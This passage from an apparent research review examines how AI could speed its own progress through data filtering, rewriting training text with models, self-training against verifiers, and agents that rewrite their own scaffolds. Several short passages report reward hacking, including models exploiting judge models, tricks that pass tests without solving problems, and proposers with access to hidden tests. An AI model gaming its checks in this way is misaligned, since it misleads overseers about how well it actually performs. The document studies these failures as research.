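*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) is a public contest in which everyone uses the same training recipe and competes only on data. The organisers started with 240 trillion tokens and ran 416 baseline experiments. Changing only the details of the filter moved the MMLU score of a 7-billion-weight model trained on 280 billion tokens from 35 to 44 per cent. The final dataset kept 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 2 per cent of the pool. A 7-billion-weight model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens from it scored 64 per cent, 6.6 points more than MAP-Neo, the best earlier model with open data, with 40 per cent less compute. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored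 66 per cent but used 6.6 times as much compute.

The best filtering results came from a simple classifier that looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It outperformed a more capable language model that was asked whether each page was useful. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that the classifier's examples of good text came from a forum for simple explanations and a set of instructions and answers, while its examples of bad text were ordinary web pages. The study also found that such a classifier may reject news articles because of their format.

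Data research also seems to need fewer large experiments than research on architectures. Li and colleagues compared ten datasets at several model sizes. Scores for models with 412 million weights had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 7 billion, and scores at 2.8 billion had a correlation of 0.98. Each run at 412 million weights took 26 chip-hours, compared with 3,700 at 7 billion. An automated researcher short of compute could therefore do much of this work on small models, at least within the range tested.

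Filtering gives a limited gain because a stricter filter leaves less text. *GneissWeb* (2025) notes that lowering FineWeb-Edu's minimum score from 3 to 2 increases the text kept from 1.3 to 5.4 trillion tokens. Even SmolLM2, an open model with only 1.7 billion weights, was trained on 11 trillion tokens. Developers who need more text have to accept worse pages, repeat good ones or make new text.

### Rewriting pages

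Developers have a language model restate existing pages as clear prose, questions and answers, or summaries, then mix the results with original text. Pratyush Maini and colleagues introduced this method in *Rephrasing the Web* (2024). They used a 7-billion-weight model to restate pages from C4, a noisy web dataset, and trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights about three times as fast. Nvidia extended the method to about two trillion tokens in its Nemotron-CC dataset. In the company's own test, 8-billion-weight models trained for a trillion tokens scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU with a high-quality part of Nemotron-CC than with DataComp-LM's dataset.

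Since then, three larger studies have compared ways of rewriting. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta trained over 1,000 models on rewrites, AI-written textbooks and web pages in different proportions (*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, 2025). Maini, Dorna and colleagues at DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, tested a mixture of many rewriting styles (*BeyondWeb*, 2025). Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues compared prompts, rewriters and source pages, and released a dataset, FinePhrase, made with the best combination (*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, 2026).

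| Study | Model trained | Training tokens | Baseline | Result with rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 1 billion weights | Up to 200 billion | Unfiltered Common Crawl | Same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster |
| *BeyondWeb* | 8 billion weights | 180 billion | RedPajama, a lightly filtered web dataset | Average accuracy of 63.7%, up from 56.6% |
| *BeyondWeb* | 8 billion weights | 180 billion | Nvidia's best rewrites, mixed with RedPajama | Average accuracy of 63.7%, up from 61.1% |
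| Niklaus and colleagues | 1.2 billion weights | 21 billion | DataComp-LM's filtered pages | Average score of 17.2, up from 13.8 |

Rewrites work best when mixed with original text. Kang and colleagues found that models trained on rewrites alone learned no faster than models trained on web pages, and the best share of rewrites was about 30 per cent. In experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, training only on pages rewritten as tutorials gave an average score of 12.3, while training on an equal mix of those pages and web text gave 14.3.

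Some of the measured gain may come from teaching models the format of the tests. When Niklaus and colleagues rewrote pages as tables followed by a question and answer, the score on one reading test rose by almost 19 points, but scores on two tests of everyday reasoning fell below the baseline.

### A speed-up expressed as compute saved

The 8-billion-weight model needed only 23.2 billion tokens of *BeyondWeb* data to match the accuracy it reached with 180 billion tokens of RedPajama. At six calculations per weight per token, compute fell from 8.6 × 10^21 calculations to 1.1 × 10^21, a reduction of 87 per cent and a compute-equivalent gain of about 7.7.

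That figure leaves out the cost of rewriting. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, include it with the formula

total compute = 6ND + 4N_rRD

The new model has N weights and the rewriter has N_r. The new model trains on D tokens, and R is the share of those tokens that are rewrites. The rewriter uses about two calculations per weight to read each original token and two more to write each new one.

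If 40 per cent of the 23.2 billion tokens were rewrites and the rewriter also had 8 billion weights, rewriting would add 3 × 10^20 calculations and reduce the gain to about 6.1. This reduction is larger for small models. In the main experiments by Kang and colleagues, a 7-billion-weight rewriter produced text for models with about 1 billion weights. With one third of the text rewritten, rewriting took more compute than training. Counting that compute reduces the speed-up of 5 to 10 times to between 2 and 4 times, unless developers reuse the rewrites.

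The measured speedup depends even more on the baseline. Training on the same *BeyondWeb* data was only 2.7 times as fast as training on Nvidia's rewrites. DatologyAI also started from a high-quality selection of DataComp-LM pages, so some of the speedup over RedPajama came from filtering rather than rewriting.

### How much of past progress came from data?

Gains of this size fit Ho's suggestion that better data explains much of recent progress. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, makes a stronger claim in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025).

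In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes agrees that data has mattered a lot but says he doesn't know how much. His test case is nanochat, an open program that trains a model to match GPT-2 on reasoning and knowledge questions for about $73, compared with about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold fall in cost combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the program to its chips and 8 from better data. By these guesses, data was the largest factor, but on a logarithmic scale it accounts for 45 per cent of the gain from software, slightly less than Millidge's "most". The test also favours data, because nanochat trains on FineWeb-Edu, whose pages were selected for educational value. Data might account for less of the gain if the test measured how well the model predicts ordinary web text.

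Cunningham and colleagues cite Millidge among researchers who think a shortage of good data could slow AI progress. They contrast this view with a 2024 study in which Ho and colleagues argued that most algorithmic progress lets models learn as much from less text. Both claims could be partly true, since better data may have produced much of the past progress even if better algorithms reduce how much data models need in future.

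For a software loop, the source of better data matters as much as the share of progress that data accounts for. Byrnes's list includes material that companies pay human experts to write, which a loop without outside inputs couldn't rely on. It also includes text from larger models used to train smaller ones, which only helps the smaller models catch up. A frontier model can filter and rewrite text without human experts or a larger model.

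### Does a stronger rewriter make a better successor?

If rewriting were a strong feedback loop, a more capable rewriter would produce text that trained a better model, which would then write even better text. Three studies tested the first step by varying the size of the rewriter and training identical new models, one on each rewriter's text.

| Study | New model | Size of rewriter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
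| *BeyondWeb* | 1 billion weights | 1, 3 and 8 billion | 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2%, against 45.5% without rewrites |
| Kang and colleagues | 1 billion weights | 3, 8 and 70 billion | 8 billion beat 3 billion; 70 billion did no better, and did worse for clear prose |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 6.2 billion weights | 0.27, 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion | 14.4, 16.9, 16.7, 17.1 and 16.7 |

The benefit of using a larger rewriter levels off somewhere between 1 and 8 billion weights, far below the size of a frontier model. In the last row, the difference between the rewriters with 1 and 12 billion weights is about the same as the variation between repeated runs. A rewriter's general ability also predicted little about the quality of its training text. Among four rewriters in *BeyondWeb*, the one with the lowest benchmark scores produced the best text.

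A likely reason is that the page already contains the information, so the rewriter only has to rearrange it. Following instructions better can even do harm. Niklaus and colleagues found that Qwen 3 followed their format perfectly in a sample of 1,000 rewrites, but began 7,619 texts in a sample of 10,000 with the same word. SmolLM2 often left its answers unfinished, but its texts were more varied, and models trained on them performed better.

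These results don't rule out a benefit from stronger rewriters on harder tasks. With one prompt, the rewriter had to plan before improving a page, and the 4-billion-weight model beat the 1-billion-weight model 14.6 to 13.7. The largest model trained in any of the three tests had 6.2 billion weights, and a larger one might learn from subtleties that these models missed.

A stronger AI could also improve the recipe instead of doing the rewriting. With the same 1-billion-weight rewriter, changing only the prompt raised the average score from 11.8 to 15.3, a much larger effect than using a bigger rewriter. The strength of the improvement loop would then depend on the AI's research ability and on how many better recipes remain to be found.

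### Improving on the rewriter

Most rewriting experiments use a rewriter that was trained on far more text than the new model will be. The new model may therefore be learning the rewriter's knowledge, a source of gains that a frontier company would not have. Roberts and colleagues tested rewriting with and without this advantage.

In the first experiment, SmolLM2 rewrote training text for a new model that had 22 billion weights but used only about a tenth of SmolLM2's training compute. With 32 per cent of its training text rewritten, the new model predicted text better than SmolLM2 on ten of 16 sources, so a model can surpass the one that rewrote its training text. But a model trained only on the original pages also beat SmolLM2 on six sources, so rewriting doesn't explain all ten wins. About a third of the average improvement from rewriting came from a single source of computer code, on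 which SmolLM2 had trained much more heavily.

The second experiment is closer to a real loop. Roberts and colleagues took 5 billion tokens of web text and trained a rewriter on it once. They taught the rewriter to follow instructions using 1,000 pages (about 7 million tokens) rewritten by a much stronger model. The rewriter then rewrote the original 5 billion tokens, and they trained a new model of the same size on both the original and rewritten text, with more compute. At every size, from 550 million to 3 billion weights, the new model did better than the best model trained on the original text alone. Since the stronger model contributed so little text, most of the gain probably came from extracting more from what the rewriter had already read.

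*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) also found that rewriting helped when the rewriter and the model being trained were the same size, 3 or 8 billion weights. That test used only 1.3 million tokens of source text. Larger models gained more from rewrites, but making the rewriter more capable eventually stopped helping. Rewriting could therefore become more valuable as models grow, even if the rewriter doesn't improve. However, Kang and colleagues found some evidence that rewrites become less useful in larger models, so the trend is still uncertain.

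### Model collapse

The main experiments by Roberts and colleagues cover one round of rewriting. In a loop, each model would write text for the next, and errors could accumulate. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed that this can happen in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, where they repeatedly trained a small language model on text written by the previous version. Each version failed to learn some of the rare words and facts in its training text, so these appeared less often in its output and the next version had fewer examples to learn from. After several generations, the output became repetitive and nonsensical.

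Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that this result depends on discarding the earlier data. In their simplest model, a linear regression, each new dataset contains the same amount of random noise. If each dataset replaces the last, the expected squared error after n generations is n times that of the first. If developers keep all the data, including the original human data, the nth batch is only 1/n of the total and adds 1/n² as much squared error as the first. Since the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, the total error never reaches 1.65 times that of the first generation. Experiments with small language models showed the same contrast between replacing data and keeping it.

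Keeping the human data prevents collapse in this model but doesn't make later generations better than the first. The dataset also grows with every generation, so a company with a fixed number of chips could not keep training on all of it.

Rewriting is also safer than the procedure Shumailov tested because each new text starts from a page written by a person. Kang and colleagues found no deterioration from one round of training on rewrites, although earlier work had suggested that even 1 per cent of synthetic text could do harm. Training on textbooks that a model wrote from only an outline did show signs of collapse, and smaller models often did best when these textbooks made up less than 5 per cent of the training data.

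### How far human text can stretch

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* that the public stock of human text amounts to about 300 trillion training tokens, after adjusting for quality and repeated use. Their 90 per cent interval is 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If training datasets kept growing at the usual rate, developers would use up this stock between 2026 and 2032.

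Rewriting can extend the stock of training text by making poor pages usable. FineWeb-Edu left out more than nine tenths of the text in FineWeb. Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-quality training set with rewritten low-quality pages, and the average score rose from 11.8 to 13.0. Good pages still make better source material. In *BeyondWeb*, rewriting good pages that were already in the training set gave 49.2 per cent accuracy, while rewriting new but poor pages gave 48.6. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026), an experiment with Portuguese text, also found that rewriting helps more when the source is good.

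Rewriting can also get more use out of the same text. In the 5-billion-token experiment by Roberts and colleagues, the 3-billion-weight model got worse when trained on the original text with more than about three passes' worth of compute. With the best mixture of rewrites, it was still improving slightly at 24 passes' worth, including the compute used for rewriting. The same text therefore supported about eight times as much useful compute, though the last part of that compute improved the model very little.

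If training datasets tripled every year, having ten times as much text would delay a shortage by only about two years. But datasets grow this fast mainly because companies keep buying more chips. With a fixed number of chips, a company can't process many more tokens each year without training smaller models, so a shortage of human text would limit growth driven by chips and revenue sooner than it would limit a software loop.

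## Self-training experiments: why cheap verification decides which loops close

Rewriting rearranges what people have already written. A model can also practise by attempting problems and training on its attempts, which can in principle take it beyond anything in its training text. But some attempts will be wrong, and training on all of them equally would only make the model repeat itself. Practice helps if telling good attempts from bad ones takes less work, or is more reliable, than producing good ones. For example, finding the two prime factors of a very long number can take years of computation, but multiplying them to check the answer takes a fraction of a second.

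In their survey, Chen and colleagues found that self-improvement has been strongest where the verifier is most reliable. They rank proof checkers first, followed by tests and measurements, models used as judges, and a model's confidence in its own answers. They describe this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

### One cycle of training

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the verifier is usually a program, not another model. In each cycle, the model attempts the same problem several times, say 16, and the verifier scores each attempt 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. The training procedure compares each score with the group's average and adjusts the weights to make above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The adjusted model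 starts the next cycle.

If all 16 attempts at a problem succeed or all fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. A problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts therefore gives no signal in 85 per cent of groups of 16. Training needs problems that are hard but not too hard, and the right difficulty rises as the model improves.

In its paper on DeepSeek-R1 (*Nature*, 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes training DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a pretrained model on problems whose answers simple rules could check, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. Its average success rate on a single attempt at AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. It also began to write longer chains of reasoning and recheck its steps, although the rewards depended only on the final answer and the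 format. The researchers avoided using a model to judge answers at this stage, because long training tends to find answers that such a model would score highly even though they don't solve the problem.

### What an imperfect verifier lets through

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts, of which 100 are correct. The verifier accepts all the correct ones and 5 per cent of the 900 wrong ones, which is 45. It keeps 145 attempts in total, and 31 per cent of them are wrong. In general, if a share p of the attempts is correct and the verifier accepts a share t of the correct ones and f of the wrong ones,

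wrong share of what it keeps = f(1 − p) / (t·p + f(1 − p))

With t = 1, the results are:

| Correct attempts (p) | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 31% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 83% | 50% | 9% |

A verifier that is good enough for easy problems can be nearly useless for hard ones. A self-improving system has to keep moving to harder problems, so it needs a stricter verifier just as checking is likely to get harder.

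Some verifier errors do little damage. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent results for fixed sets of problems. Rad and colleagues proved that training makes a model worse only when the verifier accepts wrong attempts more often than correct ones. Plesner and colleagues found that a verifier with up to 15 per cent noise still gave most of the benefit of a perfect one.

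Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones. If one attempt in a thousand uses a trick that always passes the test, it at first adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the false-positive rate. But training rewards the trick as much as a real solution, and the trick may be easier to repeat. The false-positive rate can therefore climb during training, so measuring it beforehand gives little protection.

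### When a model checks itself

A model can sometimes serve as its own verifier. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines the generation–verification gap as positive when a verifier's choice from several answers is right more often than a single answer. The verifier can simply choose the most common answer.

If a model gets a question right 40 per cent of the time and its other answers vary widely, the most common answer in a large sample is almost always correct, and training the model on that answer improves it. But if the model gives the same wrong answer 45 per cent of the time, that becomes the most common answer, and training reinforces the mistake. Even when the most common answer is correct, training on it stops helping once the model gives that answer every time.

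*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied models that check their own outputs and train on the filtered results. One version of the gap, which measures how much a model can gain from checking itself, grew steadily with pretraining compute. This result doesn't show that self-training also widens the gap, which a closed loop would require.

Without outside information, models that check their own work can end up repeating themselves. In *The Mirror Loop*, Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new information per round fell by 55 per cent, and by the end the models were mostly rewording their earlier answers. After a single verification step in the third round, they began to add new information again.

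### Models that write their own exercises

A model that has mastered all the available problems stops learning from them. In self-play, a proposer writes new problems and a solver attempts them, often with the same model in both roles. The proposer earns a reward for problems that are difficult for the solver. In Absolute Zero (2025), the proposer writes short programs, and running them gives the correct answers. R-Zero (2025) has no such check and relies on signals from the model itself, such as agreement among its answers. Both start with a pretrained model and no human-written tasks.

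*R-Diverse* (2026) reports that self-training often becomes unsustainable after early gains, partly because the proposer returns to old kinds of problem or rewords a problem without changing the reasoning it requires. In *Tool-R0* (2026), which used self-play to teach models to use software tools, smaller models usually peaked around the third round, but a model with 3 billion weights was still improving after five.

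Pu and colleagues investigated the breakdowns by training a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the output of short Python programs. A filter admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the filter, accuracy rose from about 14 per cent to 71 per cent when the rewards came from running the programs, and to 67 per cent when the reward for predictions depended only on whether the model's own answers agreed with each other. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1 per cent under every reward they tried.

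When the reward was agreement, the unfiltered solver learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. When the reward came from running the programs, the training set filled with programs whose output could change from run to run, so even a correct prediction might not earn a reward. This didn't happen in a simpler language where every valid expression has exactly one value. A verifier for self-play therefore has to check the problems as well as the answers.

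The researchers then let some of the bad programs through. Accuracy was still 65 per cent when the filter admitted a fifth of them, but only 0.4 per cent when it admitted two fifths. Trouble was visible in the training data at a much lower leak rate. With a 5 per cent leak, the gap between the solver's agreement score and its true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44, although test results hardly changed. The exact thresholds may not be reliable. A 5 per cent leak did almost no harm when present from the start, but when the researchers introduced it after 150 steps of strict filtering, accuracy ended at 48 per cent instead of 69.

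Learning also stopped when the filter was strict. The solver improved quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly while it practised on stored problems, and stagnated after about 440. Late in training, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's outputs were suitable for the training set.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, kept self-play going for longer. They used 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a program can check every proof. One copy of the model, the proposer, wrote simpler problems related to theorems that the solver had not yet proved, and another copy, the guide, scored them for relevance and clarity. The system proved almost 10 per cent of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning had never solved, although it generated twice as many outputs. Its 7-billion-weight solver eventually overtook a 671-billion-weight model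 that had four attempts at each theorem, but the curve they fitted to the results levels off with about a third of the theorems unproved.

Without the guide, more than 80 per cent of the proposer's problems became tangled statements joined by "or", which the solver could prove but learned little from. This lowered the final success rate on the fitted curve only from 67.1 to 65.5 per cent. When the researchers also stopped showing the proposer the unsolved theorems, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The theorems, which came from a collection of existing mathematics problems, seem to have helped more than the guide did. A system that had to choose its own goals would not have such theorems to guide it.

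Loss of variety also causes plateaus. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the entropy of Absolute Zero models, which is the spread of their possible outputs, shrank during training. A solver that gives almost the same answer every time tends to solve a problem always or never, so comparing its attempts gives no training signal. Bailey and colleagues saw this with one reinforcement learning method, and adding self-play to it brought essentially no improvement.

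### New abilities or sharper ones?

Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards adds little to what a model can do. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) summarizes their argument as saying that this training mainly sharpens reasoning the original model could already produce. One way to test this is to give the original model many attempts at each problem. If it then solves everything the trained model can, training has reduced the number of attempts needed without adding new solutions.

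The Lean results are evidence against the strongest form of this view, because self-play proved more theorems than repeated sampling from the original model. The original model might still have found the same proofs with far more attempts. It had also already undergone extensive reinforcement learning on Lean, so the experiment provides little evidence about ordinary pretrained models.

Sharpening could still drive a software loop for some time. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 90 per cent, it completes the task 35 per cent of the time, even though it could already do every step before training. But sharpening can't supply a step that the model never takes. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that models can't learn some search procedures from worked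 examples, even when a program can check the results.

### Exploited tests and model judges

Training can fail even with a sound test. Chen and colleagues describe experiments by Lin in which models learned to write code with a pass-or-fail reward. Success rates rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. Two standard methods of limiting changes to the model didn't prevent the collapse. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* reports that stopping training early recovered part of the lost accuracy.

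Essays, plans and research proposals have no pass-or-fail test, so developers often use another model as the judge, sometimes with a list of criteria. In an early study that Chen and colleagues cite, model judges agreed with people about 80 per cent of the time, but were biased towards longer answers and their own writing. If a judge accepted 80 per cent of good answers and 20 per cent of bad ones, and only a tenth of the answers were good, 69 per cent of those it accepted would be bad.

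A judge made from the same model may also share its blind spots. Tan and colleagues found that self-generated rewards can favour the mistakes a model is most confident about. Researchers have started training judges with the same methods used to train the models they judge, but Chen and colleagues say it is still open whether this solves the circularity or only moves it.

*SCOPE* (2026) gives the judge outside information to work from. One copy of a model writes tasks about a document and a second answers them. A third, which never changes, acts as the judge: it writes a rubric from the document, scores the answers and rejects poor tasks. Without this filtering, the task writer drifted towards generic questions unrelated to the document. Having the document makes judging easier, but the judge's competence still limits what the other two copies can learn.

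### Which AI research is cheap to check?

AI research includes both very cheap and very expensive checks:

| Work | Check | Cost or delay |
|---|---|---|
| A faster kernel | Compare its output and speed with the old one | Seconds to minutes |
| A better data filter | Train a small model on the filtered text | About a day on one chip in the DataComp-LM experiments |
| A new architecture for frontier models | Train a frontier-sized model | Three months or more for some training runs |
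| A research direction | See whether it leads to useful results | Often years, with no record of what another direction would have produced |

Reinforcement learning and automated search suit the first two kinds of work best. Systems such as AlphaEvolve already take advantage of this by writing and testing programs.

A small experiment can act as an imperfect verifier of a new architecture. Suppose one idea in a hundred improves a frontier model, and small experiments accept every such idea and 5 per cent of the others. A company then has to test about six ideas at full scale for each one that works, instead of a hundred, but those tests still take compute. If AI researchers produced ten times as many ideas of the same quality, the company would need ten times as many full-scale tests to use them. Reducing the false-positive rate to 1 per cent would cut the tests per success from six to two.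 Better small experiments could therefore help a software loop more than extra ideas.

Research direction is the hardest part to check, and Chen and colleagues conclude that this is why people still set it. It may become partly checkable. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed. A company could use its records of past experiments to train a model's judgment, since they could provide many such predictions with known outcomes, but the records cover only ideas that somebody chose to test.

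### Narrow and broad acceleration

If AI improves fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check, algorithms could accelerate while most other abilities don't. Cunningham and colleagues model this by splitting capability in two. Narrow capability helps find better algorithms, and broad capability does other economically valuable work. Only narrow capability feeds back into the software loop, so algorithms accelerate if the direct loop and the loop through narrow capability have a combined strength above 1. Broad capability accelerates only if the total stays above 1 after adding what they call a superelasticity, which measures how the effect of algorithmic efficiency on broad capability changes as efficiency rises. This term is negative if each further gain in efficiency helps broad capability less.

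If we give the two loops invented strengths of 0.5 and 0.6, and assume a superelasticity of −0.2, the total is 1.1 for algorithms and 0.9 for broad capability, so only algorithms accelerate. By the time algorithmic efficiency has grown tenfold, its growth rate has risen by 26 per cent, while the growth rate of broad capability has fallen by 21 per cent. Benchmarks for programming and AI research would then make general progress look faster than it was.

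Cunningham and colleagues expect even a narrow acceleration to include much of mathematics and programming, which have economic value of their own. How far the gains would spread depends on whether training on checkable problems also improves other work.

There is good evidence that skills transfer between closely related tasks. In experiments by Pu and colleagues, models that practised only predicting a program's output also got better at working out its input and at writing code. Evidence for wider transfer is weaker. DeepSeek-R1-Zero excelled at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, and it performed poorly at writing and answering open-ended questions. To produce the more general DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added written examples and model judges. It used the judges for preferences only near the end of training, because longer use encouraged the model to exploit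 them.

Chan and colleagues think the key question about data as a bottleneck is how widely training on verifiable feedback generalises. Cunningham and colleagues see two ways a narrow acceleration could spread to other kinds of work. AI systems could help design better training tasks for that work, or they could discover algorithms that learn from far fewer examples, which would make slow feedback in fields such as biology matter much less.

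## Experiments with fixed weights: how far scaffolds and prompts improve themselves

Self-training changes a model's weights, but a cheaper way to improve performance is to leave the weights alone and improve the scaffold around the model. Since 2023, researchers have let agents built on fixed models rewrite their own prompts, tools and control code. These experiments test Ord's view that scaffold gains alone soon run out.

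### Search with an archive

The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program from 2003 that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so current systems test each change on a benchmark instead.

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) began with a short program, the improver, that prompts a language model for better versions of a piece of code and returns the highest-scoring one. They then gave the improver its own code to improve, and judged each new version by how well it improved solutions to a test problem. Average results rose over three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. One improver produced with GPT-4 also beat the original on five new problems, by 1.5 to 54 percentage points.

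Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, let a whole coding agent rewrite itself. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each iteration has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
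3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts benchmark tasks, and joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if its score fell.

An agent's chance of being chosen as a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, so the search can return to neglected branches. An agent that solves half the tasks but has nine children is about as likely to be chosen as one that solves a fifth of them and has no children.

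The system ran for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench (real problems from open-source Python projects) and Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages). Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the method removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always branches from the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
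| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The fourth row matters most for recursive improvement. An agent that never got better at making changes still achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. Ordinary search therefore produced most of the gain, and less than half came from improved agents making better improvements. Even that share may be too high, because the full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and the version without self-modification cost $10,000.

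The archive may also matter less than the table suggests. SICA, another 2025 agent, always builds on its best version, yet *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that SICA's score rose from 17 to 53 per cent on a different sample of SWE-bench tasks.

Without self-modification, progress tapered off quickly after the early iterations, while the full system kept improving for longer. The ancestry of its best SWE-bench agent includes a drop in score at iteration 56, so that agent appeared late in the run. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether more iterations would have helped, but they say the underlying model limits the system.

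### Better prompts and better search

Some optimisers change only the prompts. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to read the record of a few attempts, including error messages, and rewrite one prompt to fix what went wrong. The optimiser keeps the new prompt if the score on those tasks rises, and can build on any version that has the best score so far on at least one task. Across six tasks, it beat a standard reinforcement learning method by 6 per cent on average, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. Error messages contain much more information than a score of 0 or 1, which helps explain why the optimiser needs so few attempts.

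Later systems make fuller use of the archive. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agents to develop by how well their descendants perform. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also gives the agent more evidence for each change, such as its attempts at two different tasks or another agent's attempt at the same task. The paper compares the two systems using the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, allowing each system 200 task attempts and 24 rewrites.

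On a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley version raised the score from 68 to 73 per cent and the Mendel version raised it to 78, which means they solved three and six more tasks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran too few repeats to know how much the results vary. On Polyglot, the score rose from 51 per cent to 78 and 93 per cent respectively. Those gains are too large to attribute to chance, but a score of 93 per cent leaves little room to measure further progress.

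In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that decides what to change next, and the agent can't edit it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this step editable too. Its agents gave themselves a persistent memory and began to track their own performance. An improvement procedure that evolved on paper reviewing and robot reward design also worked on grading Olympiad mathematics. Almost all the benefit came from the procedure rather than the accompanying task-solving code.

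This is the most direct evidence that a scaffold can get better at improving scaffolds. However, the gains on Polyglot were only comparable to those of the Darwin Gödel Machine, and *Hyperagents* says that the results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

### How much carries over

A scaffold can improve more on the tasks used in the search than on others. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 24 points on the 50 Polyglot tasks it used to select agents, but only 16.5 on the full benchmark of 225. Excluding those 50, the gain was about 14 points. On SWE-bench, the model that proposes changes has access to the hidden tests, although Zhang and colleagues inspected the agents and found no hard-coded answers.

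Less of the gain carries over to a different benchmark. The Mendel scaffold that gained 42 points on Polyglot gained 10 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks, and 13 on SWE-bench Multilingual. The Huxley scaffold gained 27 points on Polyglot, lost 3 on SWE-bench Pro and gained 2 on SWE-bench Multilingual.

Researchers have also moved finished scaffolds to other models. *HarnessCompass* (2026) reports moving one from GPT-5.4 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, where it raised scores by 8 points on the tasks used in the search but only 3.4 on held-out tasks. *AutoSaddler* (2026) tested scaffolds from a strong model on a weaker one.

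| Study | Scaffold evolved with | New model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Polyglot | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Liu and colleagues, SWE-bench | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 75.0% |
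| *HarnessCompass*, held-out tasks | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.6% |
| *AutoSaddler* | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 35.6% |

The largest gains seem to come where the starting scaffold was holding the new model back, and removing such a handicap can produce a large gain only once. With the starting agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor. Qwen solved 68 per cent of the tasks with a scaffold that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which Liu and colleagues consider the stronger model, used to solve only 45 per cent.

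Some scaffolds hardly transfer. In the *AutoSaddler* tests, a scaffold from Meta-Harness, another automatic optimiser, raised Haiku's score only from 30.0 to 30.2 per cent. *MoMHa* (2026) tuned scaffolds on Haiku and tested them on 12 other models. They beat Meta-Harness's scaffolds mainly on safety and only modestly on accuracy.

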